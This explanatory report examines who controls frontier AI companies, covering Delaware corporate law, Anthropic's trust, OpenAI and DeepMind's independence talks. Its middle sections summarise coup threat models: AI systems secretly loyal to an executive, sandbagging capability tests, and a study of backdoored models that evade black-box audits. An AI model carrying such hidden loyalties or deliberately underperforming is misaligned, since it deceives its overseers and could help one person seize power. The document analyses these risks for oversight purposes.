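# Who controls a frontier AI company: the risk of one-person control and the attempts to prevent it

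## How control of a company works

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. The few that exist include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Whoever controls such a company decides which systems it builds and releases, and in some cases that control belongs to one person or a small group. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have each tried to prevent or limit such concentrated control, in quite different ways. Meta and Musk's companies have each left control with one person.

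All of these arrangements use the same few parts of company law. Most of the parts are simple, but it is harder to see which decisions each one affects. A founder can hold most of the votes and still not choose most of the board, and a board with the legal right to dismiss a chief executive may be unable to keep that person out of the job.

Delaware law matters most. In its account of its governance, Anthropic describes itself as a Delaware corporation, like most large American companies. Other states have their own versions of Delaware's central provision, according to Open Casebook, a free collection of law-school texts.

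### The chain from shareholders to chief executive

A company's internal rules are set out in its certificate of incorporation, or charter, which the founders file with the state, and in its bylaws, which fill in the detail. Under those rules, shareholders elect directors, directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive, and the chief executive runs the company.

Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, shareholders normally elect directors once a year, and the candidates with the most votes win. Under the Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board manages the business or directs its management, usually acting by a majority of the directors present. The board chooses the officers unless the bylaws specify another method.

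Shareholders who hold a majority of the votes can also remove a director, with or without cause. The main exception is a staggered board, where only some of the seats are up for election each year. Shareholders can remove a director from a staggered board only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise.

What shareholders can't do is run the business. They vote on directors and on fundamental changes such as mergers and charter amendments, as Open Casebook's *Shareholder Voting* explains. Delaware's own guide to its corporate law, *The Delaware Way*, puts business decisions with the board and reserves shareholder consent for some major transactions. This matters a good deal for an AI company. Whether to train a larger model, or to release one that did badly in safety tests, is ordinarily a business decision, and no shareholder vote takes place on it. A shareholder with 90% of the votes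 who objects to a release has no right to forbid it. That shareholder can replace the directors, and the new directors can then give the order. (Directors who know this will probably take the shareholder's phone call, which is one reason the legal documents never tell the whole story.)

Control becomes circular if the chief executive holds most of the shareholder votes. The board can still legally dismiss him, but he can then remove the directors who did it and elect others who will reappoint him.

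### Supervoting shares and supermajority rules: an example

By default, each share carries one vote, so a larger stake brings more influence. Founders can use the charter to create supervoting shares, which carry a larger portion of the votes than of the company's value. Several large listed technology companies have such shares. Under the Delaware Code, when a charter departs from one vote per share, every majority is counted in votes rather than shares.

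In a hypothetical company with 100 shares, the founder holds 20 shares with ten votes each, and outside investors hold the other 80 with one vote each. The founder therefore has 200 of the 280 votes, or about 71%, while owning a fifth of the shares. If no other class of shares has the right to elect its own directors, the founder alone elects every director.

Suppose the investors ask for protection and get a supermajority rule, which requires more than a bare majority of the votes for a decision. The Delaware Code's *Formation* allows a charter to set such a rule for any corporate action, whether the voters are shareholders or directors. If the charter requires two thirds of all votes for a merger, the investors gain nothing, because two thirds of 280 is 187 and the founder has 200. If it requires 75%, a merger needs 210 votes, so the founder is ten short and the investors have a veto.

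| Votes a decision needs | Out of 280 | Can the founder pass it alone? | Votes needed to block it | Smallest founder stake that passes it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 141 | Yes | 140 | just over 9.1% of shares |
| Two thirds | 187 | Yes | 94 | 16.7% of shares |
| 75% | 210 | No | 71 | 23.1% of shares |

The last column assumes that any share the founder sells becomes a one-vote share. A founder with a fraction s of the shares then has 10s / (10s + 1 − s) of the votes, which is more than half when s is more than one eleventh. So the founder in the example could sell more than half of the original stake and still choose the whole board.

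The investors' veto is also weaker than it looks. The founder needs only ten of their 80 votes, so the investors need 71 to block the founder. A single investor with ten shares can defeat the veto by siding with the founder.

A veto, also called a consent right, is the power to block a decision but not to make it. Investors with a veto over mergers can stop one, but the veto doesn't let them arrange a different merger, elect a director or dismiss the chief executive. A veto also covers only the decisions it lists, so a veto over mergers and charter changes can't block the release of a model, which requires neither.

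Some rights are weaker than a veto. The trust that elects most of Anthropic's board receives advance notice of certain major actions, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as the company's outside counsel. Notice gives the trustees time to object, but doesn't by itself let them block an action.

### A special share, a nonprofit parent, a public purpose

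Supervoting shares carry extra votes in every general shareholder vote, while a special share can carry power over only the election of directors. Under the Delaware Code, a charter can give one class of shares the right to elect one or more directors, and then only that class can remove those directors without cause. If an outsider held a share in the invented company that elected three of its five directors, the founder would still have 71% of the general vote but could use it to fill only the other two seats.

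Anthropic has both devices, held by different groups. Its seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through one special share, and a trust elects and removes a majority of the board through another, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which cites the company's revised prospectus. Neither power depends on a large financial stake. Morley and colleagues describe the financial claim of the trust's shares as very small. Formal control can also be shared among several people. The seven founders direct their share by majority vote, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

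Stock exchanges also define control by the power to elect directors. In a rule filing, Nasdaq (2009) defined a controlled company as one in which an individual, a group or another company holds more than 50% of the voting power for electing directors. Such a company is exempt from most of the exchange's requirements on independent directors, but its independent directors must still meet on their own. Anthropic counts as a controlled company because of the trust's power over the board, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report on the prospectus.

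A nonprofit parent takes the shareholders' place at the top of the chain. It has the right to elect the operating company's directors, and its own board decides how to use that right. That board may have nobody above it. A nonprofit of this kind is a nonstock corporation, which has members instead of shareholders, and under the Delaware Code its acts stay valid even if it has no members. Its directors can then choose their own successors.

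Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, legal scholars at Harvard, use the term "mission guardians" for people without an ownership stake who can override investors for the sake of a company's stated purpose. They call these guardians "agents without principals" in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026). They define accountability as the power to replace someone, which seems the right test here because investors who can't replace a guardian have little influence over how the guardian interprets the mission, whatever duties the guardian formally owes. OpenAI's nonprofit does have one outside check, since Delaware and California regulate it.

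Public benefit status changes what directors may consider, but not who the directors are. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance three things under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*: the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. This duty is weak because directors meet it if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve.

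Only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue over the balance. Together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. In an unlisted company worth $100 billion, they would need $2 billion worth, so going public would let far more shareholders sue. Courts would still apply that forgiving standard.

PBC status does give directors substantial protection against investors. In July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled on the sale of a PBC for the first time, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. Courts normally ask whether directors who sell control of a company sought the best price, a standard known as Revlon. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that he could not apply it to directors whom the law requires to balance other interests as well, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction*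 (2026). A PBC's board is therefore in a stronger legal position if it chooses a safer buyer over one that offers more, but nothing obliges it to do so. Anthropic acknowledges that the PBC form permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public, and says it built its trust to fill that gap.

### Changing the charter

Each of these devices lasts only as long as the rule that creates it. The Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* ordinarily lets a company with shareholders amend its charter only if the board adopts a resolution proposing the change and holders of a majority of all the outstanding votes approve it. Shareholders who want an amendment that the board opposes have to replace the board first. The ordinary amendment procedure is also enough to change a PBC's public purpose, unless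 the charter requires more.

Two protections limit what a majority can do. The first is that a class of shares gets a separate vote on any amendment that would worsen its own rights, so that class can veto the change. The second is that removing a supermajority rule requires the same supermajority. The founder with 71% of the votes couldn't remove the 75% rule alone, but could remove a two-thirds rule alone once the board had proposed the change.

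A nonprofit parent's rules are easier to change. The board of a nonstock corporation can amend the charter by a majority vote of the directors, unless the charter gives someone else a say. The directors can then rewrite the rules that bind them, as far as regulators allow.

### Formal and practical control

Everything so far concerns formal control, which is the legal power to elect or remove directors or to decide a shareholder vote. Someone has practical control if they can get their way regardless of the legal documents, for example because otherwise staff would leave or funders would stop paying.

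For deals between a company and whoever controls it, the Delaware Code defines a controlling stockholder as anyone who has a majority of the votes or the right to name most of the board. The definition also covers a person with as little as one third of the votes, if that person also has managerial authority over the business and the votes and authority together give them power equivalent to a majority holder's. A founder who is also chief executive can therefore still be a controlling stockholder after losing the majority.

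Practical control can also completely override formal control. According to what Fried and Reiter call the standard critique of mission guardians, the guardians will keep their legal powers but not use them, because they will give in to the people the company depends on. Those people are investors whose money it needs for the next funding round, business partners, a founder it can't easily replace, and employees paid largely in shares.

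Fried and Reiter think guardians may also do too much, and their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to a subsidiary board controlled by independent directors, who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission". In July 2021 that board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. The following year Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream in perpetuity, which was the opposite of what the directors wanted.

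The 2000 agreement also left Unilever in charge of operations and finance, so this case only partly shows practical power beating formal power. Fried has also served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper, which is a reason to treat the paper's framing with some care. OpenAI in 2023 is a clearer example. Its directors used their legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman then returned to the job, and all but one of the original directors left.

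### Four questions for every case

Four questions help determine who controls a company like these, because a list of share classes is not enough. The invented company with its 75% rule shows roughly what an answer looks like.

1. **Who decides?** The answer can differ for a model release, the choice of chief executive and a sale of the company. In the invented company the founder decides nearly everything, by way of a board that the founder elects.
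2. **Who can overrule them?** Someone who can replace the decision-maker has far more power than someone who can only block, or who only receives notice. The investors can block a merger, if 71 of their 80 votes hold together.
3. **What happened when someone tested the rule?** Until a real conflict arrives, a company's description of its own structure is a claim about how people would behave. Nobody has tested the investors' veto, so its worth is a guess.
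4. **Who can change the rule?** A check is worth little if the person it restrains can repeal it. The founder can't repeal the 75% rule alone, but can with a friendly board and ten more votes.

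## Why control by one person or a small group is treated as a danger

At its strongest, the concern about control of frontier AI developers is that whoever controls the most capable AI systems could use them to take over a country. Founders control many other large companies, but the usual complaint there is that they neglect the other shareholders.

The fullest version of this argument is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the effects of advanced AI. The argument depends on technology that nobody has built yet. More ordinary arguments, about uncorrected mistakes and decisions that outsiders cannot challenge, apply to today's companies.

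### Why a coup has needed many people

Even dictators depend on soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and all of them can refuse. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, according to Forethought, but attempts are rare in mature democracies. Soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A general who wants to close the parliament has to recruit many people, any of whom might refuse or report the plan.

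AI that could do those people's jobs would remove their chance to refuse. Davidson and his co-authors assume AI systems that outperform top human experts at the skills most useful for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. They also assume these systems can control robots well enough to replace soldiers and manual workers.

Forethought estimates that one project could run between 1 and 10 billion copies of its AI by 2030, if AI matches the human brain's efficiency in work done per unit of computation. Each copy could work around the clock, about five times as many hours as a full-time worker, so the project would have the equivalent of 5 to 50 billion workers. Even the low figure is more than the world's present workforce. The estimate is very sensitive to the efficiency assumption, though. If the systems need a hundred times as much computation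 as a brain, it falls to between 50 and 500 million workers, which is still far more than any company employs.

A ruler with such a workforce would also be hard to remove. Strikes and civil disobedience work because a government needs its people's labour. This ruler wouldn't need it, and could even discard the allies who helped with the coup.

### An AI workforce that obeys one leader

Forethought names three developments that would make a coup more likely, and the most visible is an AI workforce that answers to one person. Such a workforce is most dangerous in an army. A president could insist, as commander-in-chief, that autonomous weapons follow presidential orders, and in a crisis the armed forces might deploy them before anyone has settled how the weapons should respond to illegal orders. A company head has no army, but could replace employees with AI systems that answer only to them.

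In one of the report's scenarios, a company builds an AI system to do the work of its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but managers overrule them, arguing that the limits would harm productivity. This is a routine management decision and nobody is planning a coup, but the company ends up with an AI workforce that would carry out an unethical order as long as it was legal. An order to make the next AI system secretly loyal to the chief executive might well be legal.

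Replacing staff in this way also changes who has practical control. Employees have no vote on who runs the company, but a chief executive who can't run it without them has to take their objections seriously. Employees lose this power, which no charter records, when they lose their jobs.

An internal check would have to restore the possibility of refusal. Forethought proposes a rule that a company's AI systems refuse to help executives undermine oversight by the board or shareholders. It also proposes that separate human teams keep control of separate stages of development, even after AI can do all the work. Neither rule is much use if it can easily be repealed. A chief executive who controls both the board and how the company trains its systems could have the next version trained without the refusals.

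### Secret loyalties

An AI system has a secret loyalty if it has been built to serve one person's interests while appearing to work for its users or its owner. Forethought thinks an executive at a leading AI company is the person most likely to arrange this.

If AI systems do most of the work of designing new AI systems, a chief executive with privileged access to them could order the current generation to make the next one loyal to him or her. Each generation would pass that loyalty on to its successor, and an army or a government department might eventually buy one of them. The buyer may test it thoroughly, but the loyalty would have been built in long before the sale, and the company may be better at hiding it than the buyer is at finding it. A secretly loyal system could also deliberately do badly on capability tests, so that outsiders underestimate what the company has.

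The company can make this much harder by dividing the work. Different teams could run different stages of development, several people could review all the code, and access to models without safety limits could require more than one person's permission. Storing a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places would expose later tampering. But company security mostly guards against outsiders and junior staff, and here it would have to work against the chief executive, who can ordinarily dismiss the head of security.

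Recent experiments give some idea of how hard detection would be. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small, openly available models to favour one politician. In narrow circumstances, the models encouraged users to take extreme and harmful action that would benefit the politician. Otherwise, they behaved like ordinary assistants. They encouraged such action in about 70% of the conversations designed to elicit it, and in no more than 1% of comparable conversations about other politicians.

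The two researchers then tried to detect the loyalty without looking inside the models or at their training data. Testers who didn't know which politician the models favoured found nothing with five standard techniques, even if they knew what triggered the behaviour. When testers knew the politician's name, the most successful technique worked in 17% of attempts on one model and less often on the others. An automated testing agent also couldn't reliably tell the altered models from unaltered ones without the name.

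Checking the training data worked much better. A separate AI model read samples of the training conversations and picked out planted ones even when they made up a small share, although its precision fell as that share shrank. Lamerton and Roger recount a similar contrast in a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, in which one group trained models with hidden objectives and others searched for them. The searchers could recover the objectives by examining a model's internal workings, but direct questioning never succeeded under realistic conditions.

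The 2026 experiment used small models with a crude loyalty that covered a single kind of situation, which is far from a frontier system that waits years to put its owner in power. But the results are relevant to who could catch a disloyal chief executive. The methods that worked need the training data or the model's internals, and the company holds both. Outside testers who can only converse with a model would probably miss a narrow loyalty, so somebody inside the company needs the authority to give them more access.

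### Exclusive access to powerful capabilities

When only a few people can use powerful AI capabilities, the head of the company is best placed to exploit that exclusive access. Such access can come about through decisions that look responsible, and it requires no hidden loyalty or deal with an army.

When Forethought published its report, employees of AI companies could use new models with few safety limits, and the public got a more restricted version some months later. As models become more dangerous, companies have good reason to give fewer people full access. Chief executives may keep theirs, because they can demand unmonitored access, for instance by arguing that it makes them more productive. If AI also takes over the research, human researchers no longer need access, and perhaps only a handful of senior people keep it. Those people can also assign themselves more of the company's computing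 power.

Whoever controls the company could use its AI systems for political strategy, or to hack into the state's weapons. In the most extreme scenario, a company automates its own research and then most other work, raises trillions of dollars and builds a huge number of factories and robots. When the government tries to break the company up, the chief executive has the robots build an army of tiny drones. This scenario seems the least convincing, since a government would have to watch a company acquire that much industrial capacity and do nothing until it was too late. Forethought replies that general-purpose factories could switch to making weapons quickly, so the government might have little warning.

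The obvious internal check is to make sure that the chief executive is never the only person with access to a capability. Directors, auditors and many employees could have the same access, or at least see records of how others use the capability. The board needs information for this more than legal power, because even a board that can dismiss the chief executive at will can't respond to a model it doesn't know about.

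Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, called for broader government oversight after an AI-driven cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to a summary by CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where she works, she wrote that oversight must go beyond tests before release and cover the advanced systems that companies use internally.

### How close 2026 systems come

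In April 2025, Forethought wrote that every part of its argument required capabilities far beyond those of the time. It said the deception researchers could then train into AI systems was basic and easy to discover. The gap between existing and required capabilities has since narrowed, though unevenly.

Hacking seems closest. In September 2026 Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council, "We were attacked by AI." Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) identifies the attackers as autonomous agents from OpenAI. By early December, American security agencies had issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, and eight large technology companies were urging a rapid move to new encryption methods. In *AI #197* (2026), an edition of his weekly newsletter, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz took this as a warning that AI will gain capabilities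 people haven't planned for, although he was still waiting for the situation to become clearer.

It is less certain how soon a company could do without its staff. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported in November 2026 on the acceleration of AI research, and *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) ranked the report among that week's three big stories. Yet the companies still employ thousands of people, and a chief executive who needs a large staff can't ignore them as a group. Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, was one of 1,386 people who signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. In a post quoted in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* (Mowshowitz), she guessed that the signatories were 8–10% of all employees at frontier developers, which implies a total of roughly 14,000 to 17,000.

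Individual employees are in a weaker position. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, all of whom had publicly expressed alarm about AI or unhappiness with the company. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and that it had dismissed nobody for raising safety concerns. The three believe their safety advocacy was the real reason. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right because OpenAI holds most of the evidence, which limits how far anyone can rely on employees as a check.

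Military automation is much further off. No army has replaced its soldiers with autonomous machines, and most routes to a military coup require at least part of an army to have done so. No developer has an obvious monopoly either. In December Mowshowitz called OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model but said he still mostly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. That is one user's preference between released models, and companies may keep stronger ones for themselves.

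So the head of an AI company could not stage this kind of coup with the systems known in 2026. The argument is more useful as a reason to settle the rules early. Founders write charters years before anyone knows how capable their systems will be, and a person who already has exclusive access is unlikely to vote to give it up.

### Dangers that need no coup

The simplest argument against one-person control is that even well-meaning people make mistakes. The more complete the control, the fewer people can correct those mistakes. Directors find it hard to correct a chief executive even if they have the votes, because most of what they know about the company comes from that person. Toner made this point about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in a 2024 interview reported in Fox Business' *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was ousted last November*. She said he gave the board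 inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions, so the directors could hardly know how well those processes worked.

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* (2026) relays a more specific allegation from a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. In late 2022, Altman allegedly told the board that a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model. Toner asked for the documentation and reportedly found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features. These accounts come largely from one side of a bitter dispute, but if this one is accurate, the error came to light only because a director asked for evidence.

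Toner's proposals follow the same logic. In *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, an interview with the Swiss public broadcaster SRF, she said that hardly anyone controls the AI companies. She wants them to disclose what they do, how they decide and what risks they see, and to admit independent auditors to check whether they do what they claim. Those measures would be useful whoever the chief executive was, so safety would no longer depend on trust in one person. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, made a similar point to the New Yorker, according to IBTimes UK: "We need institutions worthy of the power they wield."

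Forethought suggests that many people who would never plan to seize power might do so if given the opportunity. If so, a founder's sincere belief that he would never abuse his position is weak evidence that he won't, because he formed it before he had the opportunity.

A separate complaint is that these companies make decisions that affect the public but answer to nobody for them. Sharma and Monalisa, two researchers writing in the Indian Express, point out that governments can lose elections and citizens can challenge laws. Frontier AI companies make their decisions inside organisations that citizens can't see into and can barely influence. Sharma and Monalisa ask who decides that a capability is too dangerous to release, and why the answer should depend mainly on the firms that gain from moving first.

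This complaint also applies to companies without a controlling founder. If a founder sold their whole stake to a hundred pension funds, the public would have no more say than before, and shareholders don't ordinarily vote on model releases anyway. The complaint is really an argument for outside oversight. One-person control makes the problem somewhat worse, because the person in charge doesn't have to justify decisions even to a few insiders.

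One person's opinions can also shape what millions of people read. A newspaper owner has to work through editors and journalists, who may resign or leak, and anyone can buy the paper and see its slant. The owner of a widely used AI system can change how it answers contested questions for every user at once, in private conversations whose wording differs each time. Changes to xAI's chatbot Grok have made this a real concern. Lamerton and Roger's experiment is also relevant, because a bias that appears only in certain conversations is much harder to find than one that appears everywhere.

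Finally, concentrated control leaves succession largely to chance. A board can choose a new chief executive, but not who inherits a founder's votes. In the invented company, the founder has 71% of the votes with a fifth of the shares. An heir who receives the extra votes can elect the whole board, even without knowing anything about AI. If the charter turns inherited shares into one-vote shares, the heir has only 20% of the votes and control passes to outside investors.

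### What Altman and Amodei told the Security Council

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly accepted a good part of this case. On 23 September 2026, Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, addressed the UN Security Council at a meeting France convened. According to The New Republic's *Tech Bosses Warn U.N. AI Is “Risk to Humanity as a Whole”*, Altman said AI could go very badly in two ways: humanity could lose control of the future to AI, or AI could concentrate power in a small group of people. He also said that no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models to impose its worldview on everyone else.

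He also said that AI laboratories in San Francisco shouldn't make the most important decisions alone, and that accountable governments and democratic processes should shape them, as The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports. Altman had made much the same case in writing earlier that month. According to The Free Press Journal's summary, he welcomed the idea of independent auditors and said companies should start earning public confidence without waiting for legislation.

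Amodei put more weight on cooperation, telling the council that "no leader, no company and no nation can manage this alone," according to Mint. He promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as needed to make each system it releases safe. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*, he also asked for common global standards for testing whether models could escape control or help people do serious harm.

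These statements are not binding. Altman's principle that no one person should impose a worldview limits OpenAI only if someone there can overrule him, and Amodei's promise to slow down is only as reliable as the arrangements that would hold Anthropic to it. At the same meeting, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI, told the council not to accept the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race. He said their own choices had created the race.

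### Rival companies and governments

One objection is that competition already limits what any company head can do. Customers can leave a biased chatbot, and a would-be dictator would face opponents with equally good AI. Forethought agrees that the danger is much greater with a single leading developer, but it expects the number of leading developers to fall because training costs keep rising, governments may merge projects for security reasons, and the first company to automate AI research could pull far ahead. Rivals also can't respond to a capability they don't know about, and companies use new models internally for months before release.

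The Hugging Face attack gives some support to the defenders of competition, because the victim was able to use a capable alternative. According to Mint, Delangue said his company had defended itself with a Chinese AI model, which had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools.

Competition limits how much power one company head can gather, but it also makes it harder for any company head to be careful. Toner told SRF that after OpenAI released ChatGPT, companies such as Google skipped internal safety procedures to get a similar product out quickly. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in 2026, accused the whole industry of gambling with people's lives. Based on his account, Sharma and Monalisa describe companies that see the danger but won't slow down because a competitor might not. Competition also does nothing about a company head's errors inside the company.

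Governments may be a greater danger than companies, so handing the companies to the state would not solve the problem. Governments already have armies and police, and they can demand access to AI systems in the name of national security. Forethought lists heads of state and military officials alongside company leaders as the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. In one of its scenarios, the US government merges all frontier development into a single project, and the director it appoints secretly makes every later system loyal to himself.

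Governments are not neutral either. The Korea Times reports that President Trump told the UN General Assembly, the day before the Security Council session, that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The New Republic reports that his financial disclosures for 2026 show millions of dollars spent on shares in companies with AI projects, including Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet.

This is a good argument against relying on government alone, but it doesn't make concentrated control of companies safer. A head of state who wants obedient AI has to get it from a developer, and one founder who decides everything is presumably easier to persuade or threaten than several people who have to agree.

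### AI that nobody controls

Some people who worry about AI think it matters less who controls the companies, because advanced AI may escape everyone's control. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, an essay on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls for a globally coordinated halt to the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. On this view, company heads shouldn't be able to veto efforts to shut down their work.

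Forethought replies that its argument holds whether or not people learn to control AI. If they do, a leader can make the systems loyal to one person. If they don't, a leader might still attempt a coup with systems that only seem obedient, and might hold power until the systems took it for themselves.

Fear of losing control of AI, or of terrorists obtaining dangerous tools, favours restricting the most capable models to a few trusted parties, while fear of concentrated power favours spreading access and publishing more. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, treats this as a trade-off in which neither extreme is likely to go well. Forethought's compromise is to share dangerous capabilities with several independent parties but not with the general public.

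The fear of losing control of AI and the fear of a dictator conflict much less inside a company. People with either fear want someone other than the chief executive to be able to stop a training run or a release. The two groups would disagree about how many outsiders should get to use the model.

### Founder control as protection from investors

The best argument for founder control is that safety costs money. A company that delays a model loses sales, and investors who can replace the board may not tolerate many delays. A founder with most of the votes can accept the delays. Amodei's promise to slow down as much as necessary would be worth little if shareholders could dismiss him for keeping it. Outside guardians may also give way to pressure from investors, as the standard critique of them predicts, while a founder with most of the votes has less need to.

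This is a serious argument, and it explains why a person worried about safety might still prefer a founder to a conventional board. But founder control protects only against pressure from investors. The founder may also be racing a competitor, need billions in new funding or want to be first. A reckless founder could use the same votes to ignore investors who are worried about safety.

A company can also be protected from its investors without giving one person control. The directors of a public benefit corporation already have legal room to put safety ahead of getting the best price for the company, and a company can let people who have no shares to sell elect its directors. Both arrangements have weaknesses, and overseers who can't resist a determined chief executive may be worse than none if they reassure everyone else.

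In a speech to the Security Council reported by The New Republic, Altman warned that companies and countries can excuse nearly any action once they decide that nobody else is fit to have this technology. A founder who keeps control for the sake of safety is making a very similar claim. The claim may be true of that founder, but it gives the company no way to find out in time if it isn't.

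## DeepMind: founders who sought independence from Google

Before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, DeepMind's founders tried to keep a single company from having sole control of advanced AI. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. When they sold the company to Google in 2014, Google agreed to set up an ethics board. The founders later spent years asking for a separate legal structure for DeepMind, and Google ended those talks in 2021.

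### The sale and the promised ethics board

DeepMind sold itself to Google largely because it needed money. It began with $1.85 million from Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's investment firm, which took a quarter of the shares, according to Observer's *Google DeepMind's 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026). By late 2012 Thiel thought DeepMind was too expensive and too mainstream to invest in again, according to *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong about Mallaby's portrait of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*. Hassabis wasn't enthusiastic about joining Google, but he disliked spending his time on fundraising and resigned himself to giving up a good deal of control. Google paid a reported £400 million, or about $650 million.

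The ethics board was part of the deal and was meant to prevent abuse of the technology, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*. Three years later the Guardian was asking where the board was, in an article that Oxford Martin School's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* reproduces. This suggests that the public could not tell whether the board had met, who sat on it, or whether its members could stand up to Google. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI partly because he feared Google's control of DeepMind.

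In 2021 Hassabis told staff that an ethics board, made up mostly of senior Google executives, would review DeepMind's research and its applications. Such a board could be anything from a discussion group to a body with a veto over how Google uses DeepMind's work, depending on who appoints its members, what they can see and what they can block. Executives can give honest advice, but these executives would be reviewing their own employer, and their boss could overrule or replace them.

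Suleyman also set up a unit inside DeepMind, called Ethics & Society, to study the effects of AI and help researchers apply ethical standards. Such research and advice is useful, but nothing in that description would let the unit stop Google from doing something.

### What the founders asked for

DeepMind's senior managers negotiated for more independence for years, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy*. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reports that one option was a partial spinout. Another was a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use. The founders reasoned that a single corporation shouldn't control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build, according to the Journal excerpt in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021).

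These accounts all go back to one newspaper investigation, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the plans. Mallaby's book adds that Hassabis and Suleyman persuaded LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards making DeepMind independent, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026). Lawyers and bankers then spent three years pushing Google to let DeepMind go.

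A partial spinout would have made DeepMind independent only if Google had given up the power to elect most of the directors. Google could still have protected much of its investment, for instance through a long-term contract to use DeepMind's research in its products.

A nonprofit structure would have left Google with no shares to vote. But if the founders had picked a board that then chose its own new members, DeepMind would have escaped Google's control and possibly everyone else's. Mallaby told Axios that the classic criticism of Hassabis is that he is consumed with winning the race and being the person who brings AI to the world. A critic who believes that would want to know who could dismiss Hassabis from an independent DeepMind, which the founders' argument against control by one corporation leaves open.

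Google called off the talks in late April 2021, and Hassabis told staff on a video call that the effort was over. Google had reason to refuse, since it had bought all of DeepMind and either plan might have left it paying for research that someone else could withhold. The value of control became clearer after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and Google declared a "code red". In 2023 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, merged DeepMind with Brain, Google's own AI research group. An independent DeepMind could have refused. In the message to staff that Google DeepMind published, Hassabis presented the merger as a way to speed up progress.

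### Why the founders could not insist

The founders had the most bargaining power before they sold DeepMind. Google wanted the company and they could refuse to sell, so they could ask for an ethics board in return. Even then they couldn't push very hard, because they needed money and an early backer had lost interest.

Once the sale closed, Google owned DeepMind's shares and could choose its directors. Through the company, it also controlled DeepMind's code, trained models and name. The founders could still threaten to resign and take researchers with them, which was a serious threat because a research laboratory is worth much less without its researchers. But to carry it out, they would have had to start again without DeepMind's code and models, and find someone else to pay for staff and computers.

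Hoffman's $1 billion pledge partly solved the money problem, as it was more than Google had paid for DeepMind. It couldn't force a spinout, though, because Google had to agree to part with its shares. Alphabet, Google's parent company, will put about $205 billion into AI infrastructure and other initiatives in 2026, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). At that rate, Hoffman's pledge would last less than two days. Research was far cheaper during the talks, but an independent DeepMind would have had to keep up as costs rose.

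Delay also suited Google better than the founders. For as long as the lawyers were talking, Google kept everything it already had.

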